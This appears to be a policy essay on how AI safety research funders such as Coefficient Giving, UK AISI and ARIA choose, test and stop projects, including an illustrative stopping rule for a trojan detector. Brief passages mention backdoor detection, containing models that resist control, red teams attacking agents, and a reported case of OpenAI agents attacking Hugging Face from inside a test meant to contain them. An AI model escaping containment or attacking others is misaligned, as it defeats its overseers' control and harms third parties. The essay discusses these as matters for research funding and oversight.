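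Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify than most safety work. Understanding how a model recognises a jailbreak can help researchers build a better detector, but it can also help others write jailbreaks that work better. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) states that there is no accepted criterion for when such work favours safety. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is one sentence in a paper about something else and isn't based on a survey. But Open Philanthropy's call gives it some support, noting that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that examine only a model's external behaviour. The call also asked for new benchmarks to compare interpretability techniques.

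Kapelko's main subject is a proposed regulator that would arrange for AI companies to share data and computing, tax each deal and spend the tax on safety research. The paper's mathematics applies to any safety funder whose grants partly speed up AI. In the simpler version of the model, safety research can catch up before companies release a dangerous system only if

ρ < A ÷ (A + B)

where ρ is the share of the money that ends up making AI more capable. A stands for how much the fund would help if all its money went to safety, and is larger when dangerous systems are further off. B stands for how much the fund would hurt if all its money went to capability, and is larger when more safety work remains. If A and B are equal, the fund can tolerate up to half of its money going astray. If B is four times A, the limit is a fifth, and above the limit no amount of extra money is enough.

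This is a useful way to think about the problem, but funders can't apply it yet because nobody has measured A or B. Kapelko proposes estimating ρ with the correlations from *Safetywashing*, the 2024 study that compared models' safety scores with their general ability. Those correlations don't measure what a grant does, because more capable models may do better on a safety benchmark even if the research behind the benchmark never helped anyone build a more capable model.

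### What researchers agree on

Researchers have agreed on more than these disputes suggest. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems AI safety research should tackle. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from the United States and China, and officials from several governments' AI institutes. The result was *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which a committee of eight drafted from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, then revised several times in response to participants' comments.

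The document divides technical research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Misinformation, privacy and effects on jobs appear in the same part as loss of control, so the participants didn't treat present and future harms as rival subjects. But they organised the research by the stage at which it applies rather than by how much each harm matters, so a funder still has to decide how to divide its money between present and future harms.

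The other disputes also remain. The participants limited the document to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but the dispute about capability is largely about which research fits that description. They defined basic terms such as alignment and control but did not claim their definitions were better than others. They also left out policy research.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment, and they call for better ways to make measurements precise and repeatable. It is valuable that competing companies and countries agree on this. A funder can use the document to find topics, but not to judge whether a finished project succeeded.

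### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Without an agreed outcome, funders have to rely on indirect signs of progress. Campos and Schiff point out that people choose these signs based on where they think AI is heading, so two funders can reach opposite conclusions about the same project. They contrast this with the environmental movement, which can measure water quality, wildlife diversity and carbon emissions.

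Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had given about $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say the funder they lead prioritises the highest-stakes risks, mainly catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They are often sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. For their own grants, this settles the dispute over which harms to prioritise, but critics like Gebru would object to the choice. Berger and Oehlsen divide the work into making AI's abilities and risks more visible, developing technical and legal safeguards, and training people and building institutions.

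Berger and Oehlsen are much less certain about which approaches will work, so they also fund people who disagree with them and with each other. For example, they supported a group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop dangerous pathogens, and the think tank RAND, which found that the models of the time didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions, and both could be right. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in its essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged its own views. This seems sensible under uncertainty, although funding both sides settles a dispute only if someone finds evidence that favours one of them.

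In October 2025 the organisation made a more specific claim in an appeal to other donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) states that it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the next ones it would make with extra money. The article gives four reasons:

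- Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Some organisations, especially in policy, need money from several sources to be credible or independent.
- One funder dominates the field, and others can correct its mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that improvements in AI were making technical safety research more valuable.
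- The whole field is short of money. Charities spent about $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates is about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety.

Only the first three reasons could produce a gap in value between outside donors' grants and Good Ventures' marginal ones. The fourth, a shortage of money across the whole field, makes Good Ventures' next grants more valuable too.

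Of those first three reasons, only the second comes with a figure. Some organisations want no more than a certain share of their income from Good Ventures, so a dollar from somebody else can lead Good Ventures to give another dollar. Suppose that Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and one of these organisations does v units. The outside dollar then adds v, and the matching dollar adds v − 1, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on the marginal grant:

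total gain = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

With matching, the organisation has to be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant to be worth twice as much, and three times as good to be worth five times as much. If it were only as good as the marginal grant, matching would add nothing. So matching can make a moderate advantage look large, but somebody still has to judge that the organisation is better. Coefficient Giving presents the two-to-five range as a belief and shows no calculation. It may well be right, since it knows the field better than almost anyone, but it was also trying to attract donors.

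The same organisation explains its reasoning more fully in health. In 2021 it published the value it placed on preventing one DALY, $100,000, and why it chose that figure. An outsider who disagrees with the figure can substitute another and see which grants still look worthwhile, which nobody can do with its AI safety grants.

When it looks back at AI safety grants that it considers successful, Coefficient Giving mostly reports whether other people have taken up the work, as these four examples show:

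| Who or what received support | Result that Coefficient Giving reports | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a benchmark for hacking skills | Testers regularly use it on frontier models before release | Whether its scores predict real attacks |
| Redwood Research, which studies how to contain models that resist control | The UK's AI Security Institute and others now work on the same approach | Whether it would hold against a much more capable model |
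| MATS, which trains new safety researchers | 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security | How many would have done so anyway |
| BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses | More than 4,500 people have enrolled | What they did differently afterwards |

These are reasonable things to track, and a funder would be right to worry if nobody used the work it paid for. But adoption reflects what other people in the field think of the work, and they can be wrong. Doctors widely prescribed drugs like flecainide before CAST showed that the drugs killed patients.

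Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. If successful, they sent a fuller plan and budget. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months, and grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. It preferred proposals in 21 research areas and starred its favourites among them, but acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The evaluators' own backgrounds therefore partly determined which kinds of success the call could reward.

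### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, asks more of its grantees after an award. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund, which adds to the field's dependence on the companies it studies.

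More than 800 teams applied, and UK AISI shortlisted 101. The institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, a specialist the institute assigned them. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the revised plans, so nobody scored a proposal they had helped write.

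Each funder in the coalition may also score proposals by its own criteria. This lets a government, a charity and an AI company share one fund without first agreeing on what success means, but makes it harder for outsiders to know why a project was chosen.

UK AISI's innovation criterion could exclude some useful work. The institute wants projects that "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", so a team that proposed only to check whether last year's safety methods still work on this year's models might score badly. Such checks are the best available evidence on whether methods last, and the institute warns that methods for today's models may not hold up in the future.

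Funded teams receive their money monthly in arrears, once they submit reports on their milestones. At the end they write a final evaluation, and the institute's staff assess whether the project achieved the outcomes that both sides agreed at the start. This is closer to a Wellcome Leap contract than to an ordinary grant, but payment depends on submitting the reports, not on getting a particular result as a go/no-go milestone would require.

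The agreed outcomes also differ so much between projects that nobody could measure them on one scale. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is working out rules and incentives for AI systems. Both projects could meet all their targets without anyone learning which had done more to make AI safe.

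A third project could also improve capability. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, whose results should be easier to predict. If they can predict where training will end up, they may be able to steer it towards safer models. According to UK AISI, the project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. AI companies would welcome that result whether or not it made models safer. The grant could still be a good one, because companies are more likely to adopt a safer method if it also works better. But a funder that believed Kapelko's model would want to know how much of the money went towards faster training.

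The second round has not opened as planned. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said it would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October, according to The Straits Times, the government promised the institute another £120 million, which could pay for a later round. A delay might help if the institute uses the first projects' reports to decide what to fund next, but researchers who had planned to apply in the summer have had to look elsewhere.

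### The call on multi-agent safety

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems can work together, opened a narrower call, announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. It offers up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents belonging to different people and companies interact. Testing each model separately could miss the risks of these interactions. For example, two agents that behave well alone might push prices up together without anyone telling them to.

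Grants go up to $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other. Applicants had until 9 August, and the foundation expected to name the winners in the autumn. The main selection test in the announcement is whether a proposal fits one of four areas: realistic test environments, the science of how groups of agents behave, the systems that agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor and control large numbers of them. The foundation also wants to fund work that companies, for commercial reasons, won't do. This is a good principle for a charity, and it led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning award. However, the foundation has to guess what companies will do, including Google DeepMind, one of its partners.

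The announcement sets no common measure for judging projects after they are funded. That is understandable, because the area is new and researchers are still working out which collective failures to look for. The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of cooperating agents, but they all belonged to one company, so it doesn't show how agents with competing owners would behave. Some of the money will therefore go towards building virtual marketplaces and simulated organisations where researchers could observe such failures and eventually count them.

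## Which practices of directed programmes carry over to AI safety?

A funder can adopt some practices of directed programmes without the others. Hidden tests, for example, work even if people disagree about which AI harm matters most, but a promise to halve a harm requires a way to measure it. The evidence for each practice comes mostly from American government agencies, which have little proof that their methods beat ordinary grants.

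### Where ARPA-style funding fits

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues concluded that the ARPA method suits fields that have a mission with measurable goals, a technology at an early stage, and a research and development system that otherwise works badly. All four had worked on a National Academies review of ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA.

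Their example of a mission that doesn't fit comes from health research. The BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, which nobody can practically measure. The goal of "making AI safe" has the same problem, but narrower goals are easier to measure. TrojAI's testers could measure whether a detector found planted trojans, and Chen and colleagues could measure whether training reduced ten known kinds of failure. So the mission condition rules out one directed programme for the whole of AI safety, but not programmes on parts of it. Funders may then neglect the parts that are hard to measure.

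The early-stage condition relies on the S-curve, an idea that Azoulay and colleagues take from a 1986 book chapter by Richard Foster. If you plot a technology's performance against the research effort that has gone into it, the line often looks like a stretched S. Progress is slow while researchers work out the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limit. The usual formula for a curve of this shape gives

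progress per unit of effort = k × P × (1 − P ÷ L)

where P is current performance, L is the limit and k sets how steep the curve is. With L = 100 and k = 1, the rate of progress is 9 points per unit of effort when performance is at 10, 25 points at 50, and 9 points again at 90. Slow progress alone therefore doesn't tell a funder whether a technology is just beginning or nearly exhausted. Azoulay and colleagues place the ARPA method at the start of the curve, where a technology exists and could improve a lot but few people have worked on it.

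AI safety is certainly young enough for a directed programme. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) compares AI security today with information security before modern cryptography, because researchers still lack basic definitions of terms such as alignment. Parts of the field may be too young, since a director can't write useful milestones for a problem that nobody can define. AI safety also departs from the S-curve because its progress may not last. A battery design that is cheap this year will still be cheap next year, but some TrojAI detectors failed as soon as testers tried them on slightly different models. Funders may have to keep paying just to stay at the same point on the curve.

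Azoulay and colleagues' remaining condition for the ARPA method is that good ideas get stuck on their way to use. Energy inventors, for example, often need a lot of money to build at full scale and then immediately have to compete with established suppliers. The route to market is much clearer in drug development, where small companies run the early trials and larger ones buy them out. On this condition, a lot of health research suits the ARPA method less well than AI safety does.

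AI companies bear only part of the cost when their models cause harm, so they have reason to spend too little on preventing it. But they do pay for safety work that also improves their products, so a charity adds little by funding the same work. In The Learning Agency's *Lessons on ARPA “Failures”*, Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA programme manager, considers a DARPA programme a failure if the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health could have got the same results with the money. For AI safety, the comparison should include what the companies would have done anyway.

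Azoulay and colleagues also warn against adopting these practices one at a time. They think the practices reinforce one another, so a director who is free to choose risky projects, for instance, also needs to manage them actively. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has studied it for research programmes. When they wrote, only one quantitative analysis had used an ARPA agency's internal data, and it covered ARPA-E.

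### A director's power to stop work

AI safety programmes should give directors the power to stop projects. These programmes probably need it more than health programmes do, because a company's next model can make a project pointless, as ARIA found with its machine-learning award.

The best evidence on how directors use their powers comes from ARPA-E. Outside reviewers score each proposal, but directors don't have to follow the ranking. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if it had picked the proposals with the highest average scores. Reviewers also disagreed more about the projects that directors chose, which suggests that the directors took more risk. Directors then reviewed progress every quarter, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Projects gained money and time more often than they lost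 them, so active management also meant giving more to teams that were doing well.

This is decent evidence that directors use the power sensibly, but it doesn't show that the research was better than it would have been under ordinary grants. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a programme of this kind may depend on one success in a thousand, which no evaluation can measure within a few years.

Some evidence from health research favours letting scientists direct their own work. In 2011 Azoulay and two other economists found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who could change direction freely, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose National Institutes of Health grants had aims set in advance. This is stronger evidence against rigid plans than against directors, because an ARPA-E director can also abandon a bad idea. The difference is that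 the director makes the decision instead of the scientist. A scientist usually knows more about the idea, but a director is more likely to notice that an AI company is about to make it redundant.

DARPA emphasised go/no-go reviews under two directors, George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001 to 2008, but in the 1960s, when it began work on the computer network that became the internet, it mostly bet on talented people. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half. DARPA was also moving towards military applications at the time, so the reviews may not have caused the fall. But a funder of AI safety relies heavily on universities, so it should still be wary of such reviews.

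The main drawback of a strong director is weak accountability. A director who leaves after three years may suffer little if the programme fails. A director's freedom to choose projects also attracts suspicion, as ARIA has found. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that one American venture capital firm received £10.9 million one day after it set up a British subsidiary. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific skills to Britain. The awards may well be good, but outsiders have little to judge them by. A private charity faces even less scrutiny, since it doesn't answer to a parliament.

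It would help if programmes published their reasons for stopping each project. Steven Buchsbaum, another former DARPA programme manager, told The Learning Agency that researchers have little incentive to publish data showing why a project failed, so others unknowingly repeat the failure. In AI safety, a good explanation of why a method failed could be more useful than the method itself, especially if it shows which change in the models made the method fail.

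### Independent testers and hidden tests

Independent test teams with sequestered test sets carry over best. TrojAI used them for years across many kinds of model, and its results are much easier to trust than those of the Explainable AI programme, where each team ran its own experiments. Testers who plant the faults themselves can also check results immediately, while obstetric researchers have to wait to see which women fall ill.

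TrojAI also showed that hiding the test isn't enough, because a detector can score well on hidden models that closely resemble the published ones. A funder should ask its testers for another set of models that deliberately differ from those, with weaker faults or faults planted by a different method. It should hire the testers before choosing the research teams, so that nobody can adapt the test to favour a particular team.

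Hidden tests would do little, though, for a programme on, say, how a society should respond to a loss of control.

A charity might not have to build a test team from nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests the most powerful models before release. The government has also set up a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement under the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for Britain's measurement standards, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. The centre is meant to help companies bring tools for checking AI to market faster. If it also scored those tools for a funder, it would need to separate the staff who advise a company from those who test its product.

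### ARIA's Scaling Trust Arena

ARIA is trying a more ambitious shared test. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme pays for tools that would let AI agents belonging to different people deal with each other securely. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme's Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, will earn rewards for breaking them.

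ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build the Arena, explains the scoring. An agent buying a used car for its owner, and told not to reveal the highest price the owner would pay, would get a utility score for buying the car and a security score for keeping the secret. ARIA wants to plot the two scores together because an agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing but is useless. This is a better measure than a safety score alone, which a team can raise by making its agent refuse everything.

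ARIA plans two kinds of test. Benchmarks will test one agent at a time, and anyone will be able to download them, so teams can tune their agents to them. Challenges will put several agents together live, with attackers who can change their methods. A team can't memorise an opponent who adapts, so a live attack is a reasonable substitute for a hidden test. But the result also depends on how strong the attackers are. An agent that keeps 95% of its secrets against weak attackers in the spring may be less secure than one that keeps 90% against strong attackers in the autumn. ARIA intends to enter a baseline agent and a baseline red team, and if it keeps some version of them unchanged, it could compare results from different quarters.

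The testers will be only partly independent. An outside partner will run the infrastructure, but ARIA will choose the challenges and is paying for many of the tools that the Arena will test. ARIA also doesn't promise a fair contest between teams with different computing budgets, so a richer team could win partly by spending more, although ARIA plans to report what each agent's work cost.

Prizes will come from an initial pool of £8 million. The tentative plan is £250,000 a quarter, split among the active challenges, plus a £1 million grand prize each season. Winners will have to open-source their agents to claim the money, which should help others learn from them.

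None of this has happened yet. In its February call, ARIA expected the Arena to be live by the last quarter of 2026, and in March it planned to launch in October. By December it had moved the date to early 2027. ARIA has published an initial specification and is building the site with the companies Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. A delay of a few months is normal for a project this complicated, and rushing it would be worse, since the Arena will invite people to attack AI agents that control real machines. ARIA's partner must plan for threats that include agents breaking out of the test environment, and ARIA intends to set up a committee to give independent opinions on safety. The committee will matter, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that was supposed to contain them.

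### Short stages with renewal

Short stages carry over well, and they should be even shorter than in health research. A pregnancy lasts nine months, so no obstetric programme could learn much in a quarter. ARIA's Scaling Trust projects last three to 18 months and may be renewed, and the agency expects to review its most promising teams in mid-2027. It reasons that a quarterly cycle suits a technology that moves as fast as AI and lets the agency adjust its funding as it learns.

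Programme design also has to speed up. An ARPA-E director may spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing one programme. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold (2^(18 ÷ 4)) before the first project starts. ARIA opened its Scaling Trust call on 10 February 2026 and required signed contracts by 12 June, about one doubling later. Those four months exclude the time ARIA spent developing the idea, but it did some of that work through small exploratory projects rather than on paper.

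When a team must win renewal every three months, its university can't easily hire good researchers, and the team may avoid any question that takes a year to answer. ARIA deals with this by treating its theory projects differently. It judges the teams that build tools by measures such as their rank in the Arena, but promises to avoid imposing short-term metrics on theorists and agrees separate milestones with each. This is sensible and fits Azoulay and colleagues' view that one set of rules rarely suits every kind of team.

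ARIA also describes any decision to close a project as shared and made after exploring the alternatives. This is considerate, but few teams want their own project to end, so a director who needs the team's agreement will probably close too few projects. It helps to settle the grounds for stopping before the work begins.

### An illustration: a detector that gets worse

The following figures are invented, to show how a stopping rule could work. A team has built a detector for trojans, and testers score it on a new open-weight model every six months. They use ROC-AUC, as TrojAI did. Guessing scores 0.5, so the useful part of any score is its margin over 0.5. The share of that margin which survives is

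retained margin = (current score − 0.5) ÷ (first score − 0.5)

The funder and team agree at the start that funding will end if the retained margin falls below 60%.

| Test | ROC-AUC | Margin over chance | Retained margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 0.45 | 100% | Continue |
| Six months | 0.85 | 0.35 | 78% | Continue |
| Twelve months | 0.70 | 0.20 | 44% | Stop |

The director stops the project at the third test, a year after the first. A score of 0.70 might have looked respectable on its own, but the rule makes clear how much the detector's performance has fallen. The rule also gives the team a reason to build a detector that lasts instead of one that fits a single model.

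The team could game the rule by doing badly on the first test. A detector that started at 0.70 would only have to stay above 0.62, so it could survive with a lower score than the one that ended the other project. The funder could prevent this by also requiring a minimum score, such as 0.75, on every test.

The team might also adjust its detector for each new model. This is fair if the contract allows it, but the test then measures how quickly the team can adapt rather than how well the original method lasts. A user would want to know both, so the testers could run an unchanged copy of the detector alongside the updated one.

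A small test could produce the wrong decision by chance. The cutoff here is a ROC-AUC score of 0.77. Suppose the testers used 12 models, six of them with trojans. A standard approximation for the error in ROC-AUC implies that a detector whose true score was 0.85 would fall below the cutoff roughly one time in four. With 200 models this would almost never happen, but someone would have to make them each time, and TrojAI made only 12 for its first round on language models.

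A falling score would be most misleading if the new test were simply harder. Trojans in one model may be easier to find than trojans in another, so the score could fall because of the model the testers chose or the way they planted the trojans. The testers could check this by running the same simple detector every time. If its score also fell sharply, the director would have a good reason to wait. Even a steady score on open-weight models would leave some doubt about frontier models, which are a few months ahead and which the testers can't inspect internally.

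Even when stopping a project is the right decision, its lessons could be lost. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, told The Learning Agency that countless DARPA AI projects had failed to solve their problem but still advanced the field. A director who ends the detector project should pay the team for another month or two to find out why the detector failed on the third model.

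### Teams drawn from several disciplines

Mixed teams make as much sense in AI safety as in health, though the evidence that they produce better results is weak in both fields. A programme on chatbots and suicidal teenagers needs clinicians as well as programmers, and one on power grids needs engineers who know how grids fail.

ARPA directors often put teams together themselves. Robert Taylor of DARPA awarded the contract for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to a group that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman rather than to the large contractor Raytheon, because he thought it was a better cultural fit. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a study that found MIT researchers were more likely to work with new collaborators if DARPA funded them than if other agencies did. So DARPA does seem to connect people, though the new collaborations aren't necessarily good.

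AI safety has a gap to bridge, because safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own groups. ARIA has tried to mix other groups. Before the main call for its Scaling Trust programme, it funded short projects on subjects as different as supply-chain records and molecular memory. It now runs a service that helps applicants find partners, and it plans gatherings where theorists explain their work to the engineers building tools. These practices cost little and are worth copying. But a director who introduces researchers to each other has to be careful with ideas shared in confidence, because researchers who think a funder has passed their unpublished ideas to a rival will stop sharing them.

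Very short stages work poorly for teams that mix disciplines. Three months may be barely enough for a cryptographer and a psychologist to agree on what they are studying, so a funder might give such teams a longer first stage.

### A named user of the result

A directed programme should know who will use its results, and AI safety funders will find this harder than DARPA does. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, commented on The Learning Agency's article that DARPA succeeded partly because it had possible adopters in the Defense Department. The economist David Mowery went further in testimony to Congress in 2006, calling this single customer essential. Azoulay and colleagues are less sure, because the military now buys only a small fraction of the world's computers and chips. They think a clear mission matters more.

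ARPA-E, which has no single customer, set up a team to help its researchers bring their inventions to market. The National Academies review still concluded that ARPA-E should rethink that work. The health programme In Utero found an organisation to develop its tests only near the end of the programme.

The natural user of a safety method is a frontier developer, which may decline to use it. A funder can ask a developer in advance to try the method if it passes a stated test, but this gives the developer influence over what the programme studies, and the developer will tend to favour methods that also make its models sell better. Naming at least one user outside the industry as well is safer. For a tool that detects trojans or deception, that user could be a public testing body, which would only need to agree to run the tool on models it already examines.

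Governments can also create demand by buying products. Through the first awards of a £180 million scheme, the British government is acting as an early customer for AI companies, which test their products on real public-sector problems and keep the intellectual property. The first two winners are working on military AI and cheaper computing, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, so neither project is mainly about safety. But a government could use the same approach to offer to buy a proven way to monitor its own AI agents.

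ARIA plans to fund adoption of the Scaling Trust tools from mid-2027, partly by placing engineers inside organisations that might use them. This is practical, though ARIA would do better to sign up one or two of those organisations now, so they can report problems with the tools while the teams are still building them.

### A numerical outcome target fixed at the start

Setting numerical targets mostly doesn't carry over to AI safety. Such targets work well in directed programmes when they mean the same thing at the end as at the beginning. In 2010 ARPA-E began a programme on grid electricity storage that funded only teams that could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. According to Azoulay and colleagues, that figure then became the industry's usual benchmark.

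ARPA-E set a technical target, even though its mission includes cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A new battery's effect on emissions may take decades to appear, so it couldn't be used to judge a three-year project. In Utero similarly promised tools good enough to halve stillbirths and left achieving that reduction for later. An AI safety funder could therefore copy health programmes faithfully without promising a given fall in AI accidents.

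Even technical targets are hard to set in AI safety. If a funder had demanded in 2024 that a model resist 90% of a fixed set of jailbreaks by 2027, developers might have reached that level without the funder's help, while attackers moved on to other methods. ARIA revises the thesis behind its Scaling Trust programme in numbered versions, and one revision removed game theory for AI from the core research areas. It describes success at the end of the programme, including real demonstrations and wide use, without giving figures.

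A director with no fixed target can declare almost anything a success, so it would be better to set a firm target for each stage and keep the same method of testing for the whole programme. For example, a funder could announce in January that testers will take the most capable open-weight model available on 1 June, build a hidden test from it, and pass any team that closes at least half the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one. Because the rule is set before anyone knows which model will be used, neither the funder nor the teams can adjust it to suit the result.

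Targets that change at every stage make long-term progress harder to see. ARIA will have this problem in the Arena, where it may add or retire challenges each quarter. Keeping a few old tests running, even after they become too easy, would take little effort and would show whether a new tool had broken something that used to work.

### A hard end date

Fixed end dates carry over for projects and directors, but not for the tests. They stop a funder from supporting a group merely because it always has. Cerf also credits DARPA's success partly to its having no laboratories of its own to fund, and to managers who serve limited terms.

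Many findings from medical programmes stay useful after the funding ends. If In Utero's blood test turns out to predict pre-eclampsia, it will probably still do so in ten years. A detector of deceptive AI behaviour may need retesting whenever a developer releases a new model. If the test team disbands along with the researchers, nobody will know when the detector stops working, and people may go on trusting it.

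So an AI safety funder should budget for testing after the research ends. This needn't be expensive, because running an existing detector costs much less than inventing one, although building new test models can be slow. ARIA hopes that companies and users will continue the cycle of improvement once Scaling Trust ends, and they might if the tools are popular. But customers tend to pay for features they notice, and they can't easily notice when a safety tool becomes less reliable.

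The end date can move earlier but not later. If the work has lost its purpose after 14 months, the director should end it then.

### Do AI safety funders know too little about ordinary philanthropy?

Some people in the field have the opposite complaint, that AI safety funders have learned too little from other charities. In a 2025 forum post, the head of an advocacy group that several of these funders had turned down said he had reviewed the careers of staff at five of them. He found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has supplied much of AI safety's money. He argued that the funders therefore rely on intuition, and that they should publish scoring rubrics, which state how many points a proposal can earn for each criterion. He had used such rubrics to run grants for homelessness services.

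He has an obvious interest in the matter, and he was writing about policy and advocacy grants, so his survey is weak evidence about people who fund technical research. But part of the complaint is right. Writing down the criteria before reading the proposals takes little effort, helps applicants decide whether to apply, and makes it harder for a funder to favour familiar people without noticing. Funders can do this without a good measure of the final outcome.

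Scores would help less with choosing the best proposals. A homelessness funder can award points for the share of promised flats that a charity provided last year, and those flats are close to what the funder wants. The post acknowledges that AI policy funders can't learn from results as malaria funders can. An AI safety funder would mostly award points for things like experience, clear plans and published papers, which may or may not lead to safer AI. ARPA-E's record is also evidence against following scores mechanically, since its directors often departed from them. The post's approach is compatible with such departures if the funder explains them, and ARPA-E's directors do have to justify their choices to the agency's leaders.

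The post understates the risk of cheating. It argues that gaming a rubric with enough well-chosen criteria isn't worth the trouble, just as a restaurant can't easily pass a hygiene inspection without cleaning its kitchen. That may be true of advocacy groups, but AI research teams can keep adjusting a method until its score rises, as TrojAI's teams did with their probabilities. Someone who had run tests for TrojAI would expect this, while a grantmaker from an ordinary foundation might not.

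AI safety funders should therefore hire from outside their own circle. They lack grantmaking experience, and for a directed programme they also need people who have written contracts with stopping points, managed an independent test team and ended a project that its researchers still believed in. Those people are more likely to come from DARPA, IARPA or a drug company than from a traditional charity.
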